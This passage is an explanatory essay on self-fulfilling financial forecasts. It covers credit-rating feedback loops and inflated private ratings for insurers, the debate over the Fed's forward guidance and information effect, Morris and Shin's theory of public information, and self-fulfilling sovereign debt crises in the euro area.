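Before the bad news, an A rating is accurate because a company rated A has a 2% chance of default, but a BB rating would also be accurate because the extra interest would raise that chance to 15%. A BBB rating would be inaccurate. In terms of the equation for price forecasts, A and BB are both fixed points. An agency judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer A, although BB makes default more than seven times as likely. Manso concludes that agencies should also consider how their ratings affect a borrower's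 survival.

The bad news adds only two percentage points to the chance of default, but it makes the A rating inaccurate. BBB would be inaccurate too, so an accurate agency has to cut the rating from A to BB. Manso shows that small shocks can lead to downgrades of several notches, or even to immediate default, without any error by the agency. Someone who saw only the sudden downgrade might reasonably suspect that the agency had been inattentive or had panicked.

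An accurate rating always exists if a worse rating never makes default less likely. Grunberg and Modigliani's proof can't guarantee this, because it needs a continuous relation and ratings move in steps. The agency can find an accurate rating by starting with the best grade, working out the company's risk at that grade, moving to the grade that matches the risk, and repeating these steps until the grade stops changing. In the last column, A leads to BBB, BBB leads to BB, and BB is accurate. No correction raises the rating, so the process must stop, and it stops at the highest accurate rating. Starting from the worst grade and moving up would find the lowest.

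The agency could aim to publish the highest accurate rating, but in trying to be kind it may publish one that is too high to be accurate. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) models an agency that inflates its ratings but still gives creditors some information. Its high ratings can help weak companies borrow and take on risky projects in the hope of recovery, which may leave the economy worse off than it would be without the agency.

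By September 15, a higher rating for AIG probably would not have been accurate, because lenders were already pulling out before the downgrades. A healthier company with the same contracts might have justified a higher rating if it had received one. Government debt can also have more than one self-fulfilling outcome, as investors feared during the euro-area crisis.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

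The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, set out to weaken these loops in October 2010. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) called for removing rating thresholds from laws and regulations, and also covered private collateral agreements like AIG's. The Board was worried about cliff effects, but it also argued when it announced the principles that an official "seal of approval" for ratings had weakened investors' own ability to judge credit risk. The Board can't make law, so it was up to each country to act.

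In July 2010, section 939A of the Dodd–Frank Act, the main US financial reform law after the crisis, had already ordered federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators redefined an investment-grade bond as one with a low risk of default and an expectation of full and timely repayment, and left banks to judge which bonds qualify. They also set a single capital requirement for ordinary loans to companies, so a bank using the standard method needs at least $8 of capital for every $100 lent, whether the borrower is very safe or close to junk.

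A single capital requirement for all companies can't produce a cliff effect, but it doesn't reward banks for lending to safer ones. Insurers faced a milder version of this problem before 2021, when AAA and A− bonds carried the same capital charge. They tended to buy the riskiest, highest-yielding bonds in each category. Finer categories reduce that incentive and make each step in the charge smaller, but they give insurers a reason to care about every notch of a rating.

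Insurers' capital charges on mortgage bonds now depend on a shared model's estimates of future losses, which can differ widely from agencies' ratings. AAM, an investment manager for insurers, published results for one class of mortgage bonds in which about 72% of the bonds rated BBB qualified for charges in the A-to-AAA range because the model predicted no losses. Using the model removes the agencies' influence over the charge, but an error in it could affect every insurer at once.

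Section 939A binds only federal agencies. State insurance regulators, the ECB and many bank regulators outside the United States still use ratings, as do private funds and contracts. The IMF's *Reducing Role of Credit Ratings Would Aid Markets* also recommended abolishing rules that tie purchases or sales to ratings, but predicted that smaller and less sophisticated investors would keep relying on them. This reliance may be harder to change than the rules, since small investors have few other ways to judge thousands of bonds.

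### Private ratings for insurers

Ratings have become more important in one part of American insurance since these reforms. Insurers can use private letter ratings, which count towards the capital charge exactly as public ratings do. The agency discloses such a rating only to the investor that pays for it and to a few others, including the regulator. The reports that explain these ratings are confidential (S&P Global, 2026), so outsiders can't check them.

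Life insurers held $478 billion of privately rated investments in 2025, according to *Market Knows Best*, a Chicago Fed working paper by Drexler and Polacek (2026). That was ten times as much as in 2017, when the NAIC proposed its finer capital charges. The insurers that stood to lose most from the new charges increased their use of private ratings more than the others. Gschossmann and colleagues found the same pattern after the charges took effect. They also found that privately rated bonds had charges 1.9 percentage points lower than other bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter. That difference would reduce the capital required for a $10 million bond by $190,000.

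The difference does not seem to reflect lower risk. In Drexler and Polacek's data, 0.43% of privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of publicly rated ones. They estimate that private investment-grade ratings are about three notches too high, but this is uncertain because only 64 privately rated bonds of any grade had defaulted.

Privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than similar public ones, partly because they are harder to sell. Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for yields, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults, so buyers had apparently already priced in the risk. These ratings therefore seem to have little influence on what investors believe about a bond, but they still determine how much capital an insurer must hold against it. An insurer with too little capital is more likely to fail if several of its bonds default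 together.

Researchers at Columbia Business School also concluded in June 2026 that private ratings systematically understate risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). KBRA, a rating agency with a commercial interest, disputes their findings. The Royal Gazette reported that an earlier NAIC review of 109 securities had found private ratings about three notches higher than its own staff's ratings, but that the NAIC retracted the review after the industry protested.

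The NAIC can now overrule an agency's rating when it sets an insurer's charge. It adopted the change in August 2024 but missed the planned start in January 2026, according to KBRA's *Private Credit*. The system was operational by the summer, according to NAIC minutes. The NAIC can overrule a rating that differs from its own assessment by more than three notches, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. If the typical investment-grade private rating is about three notches too high, many inflated ratings will fall just short of that threshold.

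## Federal Reserve announcements: forecasts, promises and the information effect

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, has much more control over what it forecasts than a rating agency, which can make a default more likely but doesn't decide whether a borrower pays. The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) normally meets eight times a year to set a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans. Policymakers also publish forecasts of that rate, and they can make those forecasts come true by voting for the rates they predicted.

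### How to measure a surprise in 30 minutes

Traders usually expect most of what the Fed does, so prices reflect it in advance. Researchers measure the unexpected part with interest-rate futures, contracts whose payoff depends on a short-term interest rate on a later date. If futures prices imply an 80% chance that the Fed will raise its rate by 0.25 percentage points and a 20% chance that it will do nothing, traders expect an average rise of 0.20 points. The surprise is then 0.05 points if the Fed raises the rate and −0.20 points if it does nothing.

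The usual window runs from 10 minutes before the announcement to 20 minutes after it. For a statement released at 2 p.m., researchers compare futures prices at 1:50 and 2:20. Little other news arrives in those 30 minutes, which makes this one of the cleanest event studies in finance.

An announcement can also change what traders expect from later meetings. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2005), Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson used futures that reached about a year ahead to separate this effect from that of the day's decision. They found that statements about future policy moved long-term Treasury yields much more than the decision did.

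A ten-year yield depends largely on the average short-term rate that investors expect over the ten years. If the Fed sets its rate 0.25 percentage points higher than expected for six weeks and then returns it to the expected path, that average rises by only 0.3 basis points. If investors come to expect a rate 0.25 percentage points higher for two years, the average rises by 5 basis points.

In January 2004, the FOMC left its rate unchanged, as traders had expected. But it replaced its earlier statement that low rates could last for "a considerable period" with one saying it could be patient about raising them. Five-year Treasury yields rose by about 25 basis points within half an hour.

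### Forecasts and promises

Economists call such statements forward guidance. Jeffrey Campbell and three co-authors divided it into two kinds in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). In Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, the Fed forecasts a weak economy and therefore expects to keep rates low. Odyssean guidance is a promise to keep rates low even after the economy has recovered, when the Fed would normally want to raise them. It is named after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

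A gloomy forecast and a promise of cheap credit both lower expected interest rates, but the forecast is bad news for shares and the promise is good news. The jump in share prices after the Fed's low-rate statement of August 2011 looks more like a reaction to a promise. But shares had plunged the day before, after S&P downgraded the United States, and might have rebounded anyway.

Since 2012 the Fed has also published a dot plot four times a year. Each anonymous dot shows one policymaker's view of the appropriate interest rate at the end of one of the next few years. The dots are formally forecasts, but if policymakers feel obliged to follow them, a forecast can become a promise, and its accuracy is then no evidence of foresight. The Fed's forecasts of growth and inflation are a fairer test of foresight because it has much less control over them. A promise can even work without any action,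 as the European Central Bank's 2012 promise to defend the euro did.

### Why would growth forecasts rise after a tightening?

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive, so a surprise increase should lead forecasters to expect slower growth. In some data, they expect faster growth instead. The evidence comes from the Blue Chip survey, which collects predictions from about 50 professional forecasters at the start of each month. In *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018), Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson compared changes in these forecasts with the 30-minute surprises.

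In *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, Bauer and Swanson (2023) reproduced the result for 120 announcements between 1995 and 2014. A surprise that raised the one-year Treasury yield by 1 percentage point was associated with an upward revision of 0.92 points in forecast growth. Most surprises were smaller than 0.1 points, so the typical revision was less than 0.1 points. The surprises accounted for only 6% of the variation in the revisions.

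Nakamura and Steinsson explained the puzzle with the Fed information effect. On this account, the Fed raises rates because it thinks the economy is stronger than private forecasters do. The forecasters infer this from the decision and raise their own forecasts. In 2000, Christina and David Romer had made a similar argument about inflation. They found that the Fed forecast inflation better than private forecasters did, and attributed this to the far greater resources it devoted to forecasting. They argued that its rate changes revealed some of what it knew.

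Later work weakened the Romers' evidence. According to Bauer and Swanson, a 2004 study by Faust, Swanson and Wright found that the Fed's advantage came from a single episode, the fall in inflation in the early 1980s. When that episode was excluded, the Fed's inflation forecasts were no better than private ones.

If the Fed does know more than forecasters do, the information effect belongs to the information route, and prices become more accurate. If forecasters only believe the Fed knows more, they are revising their forecasts in response to its reputation, and any resulting price move is own price impact.

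### Three ways to produce the same surprise

Jarociński and Karadi (2025), in *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*, express the possible causes of a surprise in one equation:

surprise = a(x − y) + (a − b)y + e

Here x is the Fed's view of how strong the economy is, and y is the market's view. The Fed raises its rate by a for each point of strength, while traders believe it will raise the rate by b. The last term, e, is a departure from the Fed's usual behaviour.

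Suppose traders think the economy is running 1% above normal and expect the Fed to respond with a rise of 0.50 points. The Fed raises its rate by 0.75 points. The surprise of 25 basis points could have any of these causes:

| Cause | Fed's view of the economy | Response to each 1% | Departure from usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed is more optimistic than traders | 1.5% above normal | 0.50 points | none |
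| The Fed responds more strongly than traders thought | 1% above normal | 0.75 points | none |
| The Fed departs from its usual behaviour | 1% above normal | 0.50 points | 0.25 points |

When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates unexpectedly, private forecasters often raise their growth forecasts, even though higher rates should slow growth. One explanation, called the information effect, is that the increase reveals that the Fed is more optimistic about the economy than forecasters were. Bauer and Swanson argue instead that the Fed and the forecasters were both responding to the same public news, and that the Fed responded more strongly than markets expected.

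Suppose the government publishes a strong employment report on the first Friday of the month, just after the Blue Chip survey. Forecasters raise their growth forecasts. About two weeks later, the Fed raises rates by more than traders expected, because they underestimated how strongly it would react to the report. The next survey records the higher growth forecasts, and a researcher who compares the two surveys attributes the increase to the Fed, although the employment report caused it. Altinkiliç and Hansen raised a similar objection to studies of stock analysts.

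The eight announcements that Bauer and Swanson identify as contributing most to the puzzle are consistent with this explanation. Four came when the economy was clearly weakening (March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008), and the other four when it was strengthening (in 1999, June 2003 and January 2004).

### Adding the missing news

In their first test, Bauer and Swanson repeated the comparison for 217 announcements from 1990 to 2019, this time including earlier public news. The news covered employment, growth and inflation figures, and changes in share and commodity prices. The table shows the change in each forecast, in percentage points, associated with a surprise tightening of 1 point.

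| Forecast | Without the earlier news | With the earlier news |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.39 | +0.33 |
| Economic growth | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Inflation | +0.29 | −0.04 |

Once the comparison includes economic news, a surprise tightening goes with forecasts of higher unemployment and slower growth, as standard theory predicts. The inflation figure is negligible. The comparison now explains 42% of the variation in growth forecasts, up from 1% without the news, so forecasters evidently respond far more to economic data than to the Fed.

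The same news also predicted 12% to 20% of the variation in the Fed surprises. A 10% rise in share prices over the previous 13 weeks was associated with a surprise tightening of about 1.5 basis points. This is odd, because traders could see share prices and should have allowed for them. Bauer and Swanson conclude that traders repeatedly underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to the economy.

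Their test can't rule out a small information effect. If a rate increase lowers growth forecasts by 0.8 points through its ordinary effect on borrowing and raises them by 0.2 points by revealing the Fed's optimism, the comparison will show only a net fall of 0.6 points.

### Asking forecasters and watching shares

In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson emailed the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip survey to ask how they responded to the Fed. Of the 36 who replied, 18 said they would lower their growth forecasts after a surprise rate increase, 13 said they wouldn't change them, and 5 said it depended on other factors. None said they would normally raise them.

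Most respondents also paid little attention to the Fed's published economic projections, and 24 of the 34 who answered a question about them did not revise their growth forecasts in response. One wrote, "I trust my outlook more than the Fed's."

Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that people who sell forecasts may be reluctant to admit that they borrow from the Fed, even with a promise that their answers would be kept confidential. Records from one firm, Macroeconomic Advisers, show that it had updated its growth estimates almost daily since 2002 and had never changed them in response to an FOMC announcement. But those estimates covered only the current and next quarters, and interest rates usually take longer than that to affect growth.

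The last of the three tests used share prices. A surprise tightening normally lowers them, but they should fall less, or even rise, if the Fed also reveals good news about growth. Bauer and Swanson picked the ten announcements that contributed most to the original puzzle, where an information effect should have been strongest. A surprise tightening of 10 basis points lowered the S&P 500 by about 0.80% in the 30 minutes around those announcements, compared with 0.71% for the other 110. The index fell 0.97% after the change of wording in January 2004, for example.

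Ten announcements are too few to detect a modest information effect, but they show no sign of a large one. The dollar's exchange rate against the euro also reacted similarly in both groups.

Bauer and Swanson also found that the Fed's internal forecasts and the Blue Chip average were almost equally accurate. That weakens the usual argument for an information effect but doesn't refute it, because two equally accurate forecasts can contain different information. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has half the mean squared error of either one. A private forecaster could therefore learn something from the Fed even if the Fed's forecasts were no more accurate overall.

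### Testing both explanations together

Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi defended the information effect in 2020 with a simple rule for identifying why markets moved after an announcement. They attributed the move to good news about the economy if interest rates and share prices rose together, and to a change in policy if rates rose and shares fell.

Bauer and Swanson's explanation creates a problem for studies that use only monthly data, because an unexpectedly strong Fed response to good news can look like an information effect when the economy later grows. In their 2025 paper, Jarociński and Karadi therefore estimate both effects together. They divide each interest-rate surprise into a part that earlier public news could have predicted and the remainder, then look at share prices in the same 30 minutes. An unexpectedly strong response to old news should lower share prices immediately,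 since investors have already priced in the news and learn only that rates will be higher, while good news from the Fed should raise them.

Their data include more than 600 Fed events, including FOMC decisions, speeches by the chair and the publication of minutes. The information effect remains after they allow for the response to old news, and a temporary boom in output and prices follows favourable information. The response to old news affects financial prices from day to day but makes little difference to their main monthly results.

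The two sides disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because they study different events. Bauer and Swanson studied only FOMC decisions, and they caution that their results don't cover speeches or press conferences. Jarociński and Karadi find that information effects are more common outside the FOMC's decisions. An hour-long speech about the economy gives the chair more opportunity to reveal a view of it than a change in the interest rate target gives the committee.

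The 2025 paper also helps explain why Treasury yields often drift for some time after a Fed surprise. Jarociński and Karadi find that this drift mainly follows the information in the announcement, and that pure policy changes produce no significant drift.

Their method depends heavily on share prices, however, and a rise in both shares and interest rates can have other causes. A reassuring speech may lead investors to sell safe bonds and buy shares, which raises yields and share prices even if nobody has learned anything about growth. The later boom is some evidence that the Fed was right about the economy, but the Fed's optimism could also have encouraged companies to invest, making its forecast partly self-fulfilling. Jarociński and Karadi acknowledge that a Fed statement may move expectations by coordinating them, even if the Fed has no private information.

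Recent evidence on the dot plot is closer to Bauer and Swanson's position. *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (D'Amico, King and Torralba, 2026) covers the releases from September 2015 to June 2026. When the median dot was 25 basis points higher than Fed watchers had predicted, market expectations of the future rate rose by about 5 basis points that day. This effect hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the growth and inflation forecasts that the Fed publishes at the same time. It should have vanished if traders were learning only about the economy, so they seem to learn mainly how the Fed will respond to a given economy.

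Surprises in the Fed's growth and inflation forecasts also moved expected rates, so some information effect is possible. But the original evidence from growth forecasts now looks weak, and the stronger evidence for the effect comes from speeches and minutes.

### Why traders overweight a public forecast

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that a public forecast can have too much influence on prices even if traders know exactly how accurate it is. A trader who plans to sell an asset next week cares about what other traders will pay for it, as well as what it is worth. The others have all seen the public forecast, so it is a better guide to their opinions than the trader's own research.

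In their model, each trader sees a public forecast and has a private estimate of an asset's value, and chooses a number. The trader wants this number to be close to both the true value and the average of the other traders' numbers. The matching motive, r, is the weight on the second aim. Suppose r is 0.5, the public forecast and private estimates are equally precise, and errors in the private estimates cancel out across traders.

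If traders cared only about the true value, they would give each source a weight of 1/2. But if everybody does that, the public forecast makes up half of the average that each trader wants to match. The best choice for any one trader is then to give it a weight of 5/8. If everybody uses 5/8, the best choice rises to 21/32, and the process settles at 2/3. In general, the weight on the public forecast is

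p / (p + (1 − r)q)

where p is the precision of the public forecast and q that of the private estimates. Precision is 1 divided by the average squared error. With p and q both equal to 1 and r at 0.5, the formula gives 1/1.5, or 2/3.

If the asset is worth $100 and the public forecast is mistakenly $106, traders who cared only about the true value would choose an average of $103. Traders who also want to match one another choose an average of $104. The extra $1 is own price impact, because it comes from that wish to match and not from anything in the forecast. In the equation for price forecasts, λ is 2/3.

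Morris and Shin concluded that better public information can leave society worse off. In their model, traders' gains from matching one another cancel out across the group, so society benefits only when the numbers they choose are close to the true value. If private information is good and the public forecast is poor, traders may follow the forecast so closely that they end up further from the truth than they would without it. This seemed to be an argument for central banks to publish less.

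### Svensson's reply

The economist Lars Svensson accepted the mathematics but drew the opposite conclusion in a 2006 comment. He showed that in this model, making the public forecast slightly more precise does harm only if the matching motive is greater than 0.5 and the forecast is less than one-eighth as precise as a trader's private information. If the forecast is at least as precise as the private information, publishing it is always better than publishing nothing.

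The loss can be small, as in the example with equal precision. If the average squared error is 1 for traders who use only their private estimates, it falls to 0.50 when they give both sources equal weight. At the weights they choose, it is 0.56. The matching motive therefore removes about a ninth of the benefit of publication.

Publication is harmful only under much less favourable assumptions. If the matching motive is 0.75 and the public forecast is one-sixteenth as precise as private estimates, traders give the forecast a weight of 20% when the ideal is about 6%. Their average squared error is then 28% higher than it would be without the forecast.

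Bauer and Swanson's comparison of forecasts supports Svensson, at least for the Fed. The Fed's forecasts are about as accurate as the Blue Chip average, and an average is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast. But Svensson's reply assumes that traders know how precise the public forecast is. If they overestimate its precision, they will give it too much weight even if they have no wish to match one another.

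### Too little weight at first, too much later

Traders seem to give the dot plot too little weight on the day of its release, although it is a good place to look for overweighting because they all see it at the same moment. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that after a 25-basis-point surprise about the rate two years ahead, the market's expectation rises by only 5 basis points that day, but by a total of about 18 within two quarters. The Fed's actual rate also ends up about 18 basis points higher than traders had expected before the surprise. Both 18-point estimates are uncertain, with margins of error about as large as the estimates themselves.

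Such a pattern is harder to interpret in the dots than in forecasts of a share price, because the people who draw up the dots also help to set the rate. They may have foreseen what the economy would require, or they may have kept to a plan because they had published it. In share-price forecasts, the same pattern would suggest that traders had underrated the forecasters' skill.

Forecasters seem to rely on the dots for too long after the Fed publishes them. Engstrom (2026), in *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, found that the dots predicted interest rates better than surveys of forecasters and several market-based measures at many horizons. But the Fed updates the dots only once a quarter, so they go out of date as economic news arrives. Forecasters' later errors were related to the gap between their current expectations and the previous dots, which is consistent with forecasters giving the old dots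 too much weight. The pattern was weaker in market prices, perhaps because traders lose money when they are slow to adjust.

Engstrom's results are consistent with Morris and Shin's theory, but they don't show that forecasters stay close to the dots because they want to match others. Forecasters may also do so out of habit, or because an error is less embarrassing when the Fed made it too. Whatever the cause, publishing the dots can make forecasts more accurate on average while slowing their response to new facts.

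### How the Fed publishes its views in late 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, has reduced the Fed's guidance. The first FOMC statement under him, in June, contained no forward guidance (Daly, 2026, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*). Warsh also declined to submit an interest-rate projection, so the June dot plot had 18 dots instead of the usual 19. He has long argued that guidance ties policymakers to a particular path even when economic data change (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). In Campbell's terms, he thinks Delphic guidance (a forecast) tends to become Odyssean (a promise).

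His colleagues still publish their projections. In June nine of them expected to raise rates during 2026, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. In September the committee voted 12–0 to raise its target by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%. Many of the people who had submitted the projections also voted on the decision, so the rise doesn't count as a successful forecast in the ordinary sense.

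The Fed's words still move prices. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September record that traders had come to expect higher rates since the previous meeting. The official briefing the committee attributed this partly to the FOMC's communications and partly to inflation data. Investors who get less formal guidance may pay more attention to speeches, where Jarociński and Karadi found more of the information effect.

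At its October meeting the committee left the rate unchanged by a vote of 10–2. In its statement, reprinted in Dow Jones' *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026), the committee gave no likely path for rates, saying only that more information would help it decide on the right policy. Warsh also announced that the committee would use one of its eight meetings in 2027 to discuss long-term strategy, with no vote on rates and no policy statement expected, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Central Banking's *Fed designates October 2027 for its first ‘strategy-only’ meeting* (2026) reports that the Fed has since chosen the October 2027 meeting.

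The future of the dot plot is less certain. Warsh set up a task force in June to review the Fed's communications and said a new framework might be ready by the end of the year. The review was still under way at the end of November, according to 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also describes a proposal by Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, to replace the year-end projections with projections for 12 months ahead.

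Hilsenrath argues that by September investors treat the Fed's projection for December as a commitment, and that policymakers then tend to change policy in the last months of the year. Of the 39 important turning points in policy he counted since 2007, when the Fed began publishing quarterly economic projections, about two-thirds came in those months. The sample is small, and some of the turning points may have come late in the year for other reasons, such as the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. If he is right, the date chosen for a forecast has influenced when the Fed changes policy.

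## The euro-area debt crisis, 2010 to 2012: fears of default that raise the risk of default

The Fed can make its interest-rate forecasts come true because it sets the rate. Investors in government bonds can have a similar effect, but only collectively. If they expect a government to default, they demand higher interest, which makes a default more likely. The European Central Bank (ECB) blamed this loop for part of the debt crisis in which Greece, Ireland and Portugal needed rescue loans and Spain and Italy nearly lost access to affordable credit. Some economists instead think investors were mostly reacting to weak economies and growing debts.

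### High interest that makes a debt unpayable

The economist Guillermo Calvo showed in *Servicing the Public Debt* (1988) that the same government debt can have several outcomes, each consistent with what investors expect. Suppose a state borrows 100 for a year. It has an 80% chance of being able to repay up to 120, and a 20% chance of a recession that limits it to 105. Lenders want an average return of 3% and would recover 60 in a default.

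If lenders expect no default, they charge 3%. The state owes 103, which it can pay even in a recession. If they expect a default in a recession, they need a larger repayment, R, in good times to make up for it:

0.8 × R + 0.2 × 60 = 103

This gives an R of 113.75, or an interest rate of 13.75%. The state can't pay that much in a recession, so it does default.

| | Lenders expect no default | Lenders expect a default in a recession |
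|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 3% | 13.75% |
| Repayment in good times (80%) | 103 | 113.75 |
| Repayment in a recession (20%) | 103 | 60, after a default |
| Lenders' average receipts | 103 | 103 |

Lenders earn no more on average at the higher rate, because the extra interest only covers losses that the rate itself causes.

Both expectations are fixed points, so a forecaster whom lenders trust can determine which one comes true by announcing either that the debt is safe or that it has a 20% risk of default. Even a warning of a 5% risk could raise the true risk to 20%, because lenders who believe it will charge 5.26%, and the state will owe 105.26, slightly more than it can pay in a recession. Once lenders realise that the true risk is 20%, they will charge 13.75%. In this example, the same happens whenever lenders believe the risk of default is above about 4.4%.

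The outcome would rarely make the forecaster look wrong, because the state repays in full four times out of five even at the high rate. If she were scored on the interest rate instead, her forecast would look right within days.

*Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* (Ayres, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) shows that fears of default can raise the risk of default only within a certain range of debt levels. The table applies the paper's reasoning to the example, assuming that lenders always recover 60% of what they lent.

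| Amount borrowed | Possible interest rates |
|---|---|
| Up to 92.3 | 3% |
| 92.3 to 101.9 | 3% or 13.75% |
| 101.9 to 105.5 | 13.75% |
| Above 105.5 | None, because nobody will lend |

A state that borrows 80 can repay even after a warning, but one that borrows 104 will default even if a forecaster reassures lenders. In a more detailed model that Ayres and colleagues fitted to real economies, expectations could trigger a crisis only during long periods of stagnation.

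Real governments borrow for several years at fixed rates, so the loop works more slowly. In *Slow Moving Debt Crises* (Lorenzoni and Werning, 2019), the fear of a distant default raises interest rates, which makes debt grow faster and eventually justifies the fear. If a country owes 120% of its annual GDP and refinances a seventh of that each year, a rise of 4 percentage points in its yield costs it about 0.7% of GDP in the first year and 4.8% a year once it has refinanced all its debt. The government has time to raise taxes or cut spending, but a forecaster scored after a month gets her score long before anyone knows whether the government will default.

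### Lenders who refuse because others refuse

Governments seldom pay off their debts and instead roll them over, selling new bonds to repay old ones. Suppose a government must repay 100 today and can raise 40 from taxes. If lenders buy 60 of new bonds, it can repay everyone. But a lender who expects the others to refuse to lend will also refuse, because she expects the government to default. The lenders' refusal then causes the default, whatever the interest rate.

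In *A Self-Fulfilling Model of Mexico's 1994-95 Debt Crisis* (Kehoe and Cole, 1996), Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe explained the crisis with this mechanism. They identified a range of debt levels at which a government prefers to repay if it can sell new bonds and to default if it can't. Within this range, which they later called the crisis zone, a loss of confidence is enough to cause a default. Their *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (Kehoe, 1998), published in a journal in 2000, shows that a government can shrink the zone by issuing longer-term debt, because less of its debt then falls due at once.

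Longer borrowing can have a large effect. Bocola and Dovis (2019), in a study also called *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, fitted a model of this kind to Italy. With an average maturity of five years, a debt of 63% of GDP was enough to put the government at risk in normal economic conditions. With an average maturity of eight years, the debt had to exceed 100% of GDP.

### Spain and Italy lose investors' trust

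By the end of 2011 the US government owed more relative to GDP than the euro-area governments as a group, but it had no trouble borrowing. The economist Paul De Grauwe attributed the difference in borrowing conditions to the currency, since Spain's government couldn't order the ECB to supply euros if lenders stayed away. Investors who grew nervous about Spain could also sell its bonds and buy German ones without changing currency.

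Economists usually measure this nervousness by the spread, the gap between a country's ten-year yield and Germany's. Spanish and Italian spreads were close to zero for most of the euro's first decade and below 1 percentage point by 2010, according to Foco Económico's *Self-fullfilling Profecies in Sovereign Debt Markets*. They widened in the second half of 2011. Italy's ten-year yield passed 7% on November 9, and eight days later Spain had to pay almost 7% to sell ten-year bonds.

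Yields fell over the winter, after the ECB gave banks large three-year loans, but rose again in the spring. In July 2012 Spain's yield reached a record 7.6%, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012). Italy's reached about 6.6%, according to Convex Trade's *Draghi whatever it takes*. Both countries' spreads exceeded 5 percentage points that summer.

The interest rate a government can afford depends on its country's growth, inflation and existing debt, so 7% is not a special limit. But many investors thought a government could not afford to pay more than 7% for long, and a threshold that everyone watches can give each investor a reason to sell bonds before the others do.

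### Draghi's promise and the purchases that never came

On July 26, 2012, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told an investment conference in London that the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", within its mandate. He added, "And believe me, it will be enough." Spain's bond yield fell back to 7% that day.

According to the ECB's *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi* (2012), Draghi had also said the bank might act because he thought spreads increasingly reflected convertibility risk, the fear that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a new, weaker currency. This fear can also fulfil itself, because people who expect their country to leave move their money abroad, which makes it harder for the country to stay.

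On September 6 the ECB published the terms of a new programme, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). The ECB would buy a country's bonds from investors, with no limit set in advance, if the government had agreed to conditions with the euro area's rescue fund. The ECB has never bought a bond under OMT, but Bocola and Dovis cite an estimate that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about 2 percentage points. In most of the crisis countries, spreads later fell below 2 percentage points.

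The example of the state that borrows 100 shows how an unused programme can work. If a central bank stands ready to buy the bonds at a yield of 4%, the state will never owe more than 104, which it can pay even in a recession. Lenders then have no reason to fear default, so they lend at 3% and the central bank doesn't have to buy anything. In 1988, Calvo had listed a ceiling on interest rates as a possible remedy. Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou, in *ECB Policy and Eurozone Fragility* (2014), quote Draghi describing large parts of the euro area as being in a "bad equilibrium" with self-fulfilling expectations.

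An ordinary forecaster would have found it much harder to calm the market. Investors believed Draghi because the ECB could create as many euros as it needed. Draghi also gave them new information about how the ECB would use that power, and yields fell partly in response. A bank analyst who predicted that Spain would repay would have had only her reputation to persuade lenders, and in the example she would have had to bring the probability of default they feared below 4.4%.

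### How much of the rise was panic?

De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, tried to measure the part of the spreads that economic facts didn't explain. They compared ten euro-area countries with fourteen developed countries that had their own currencies, using quarterly data from 2000 to September 2011. They estimated how spreads depended on government debt, growth, competitiveness and each country's past borrowing from abroad. They then looked for quarters in which spreads rose across a group of countries by more than these factors implied.

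In the third quarter of 2011, the unexplained part of the spread was about 5 percentage points in the group made up of Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. The countries with their own currencies had no significant excess. The results differed greatly within the euro area:

| Country | Share of the rise in spreads since early 2008 that economic facts explained |
|---|---|
| Greece | about 60% |
| Ireland and Portugal | about half |
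| Spain | very little |

Investors also reacted differently to the same amount of debt depending on the country's currency. After 2008, an extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to GDP was associated with a spread about 1.2 percentage points higher in the euro area, compared with about 0.25 points higher elsewhere.

De Grauwe and Ji conclude that negative sentiment drove much of the rise in spreads. But an unexplained rise can still be justified, because a debt ratio measures what a government already owes, while investors also care about what it may owe soon. Spain's banks, for example, had made huge losses on property loans, and in the summer of 2012 the government sought up to €100 billion from its euro-area partners to rescue them. Investors who saw this coming in 2011 would have demanded higher yields before the debt appeared in the figures.

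A government that can't create its own money is more likely to default at a given level of debt, so investors may be right to charge it higher interest. De Grauwe and Ji's comparison with other countries is therefore good evidence that euro membership made countries vulnerable, but weaker evidence that investors exaggerated the danger.

### Did the rating agencies make it worse?

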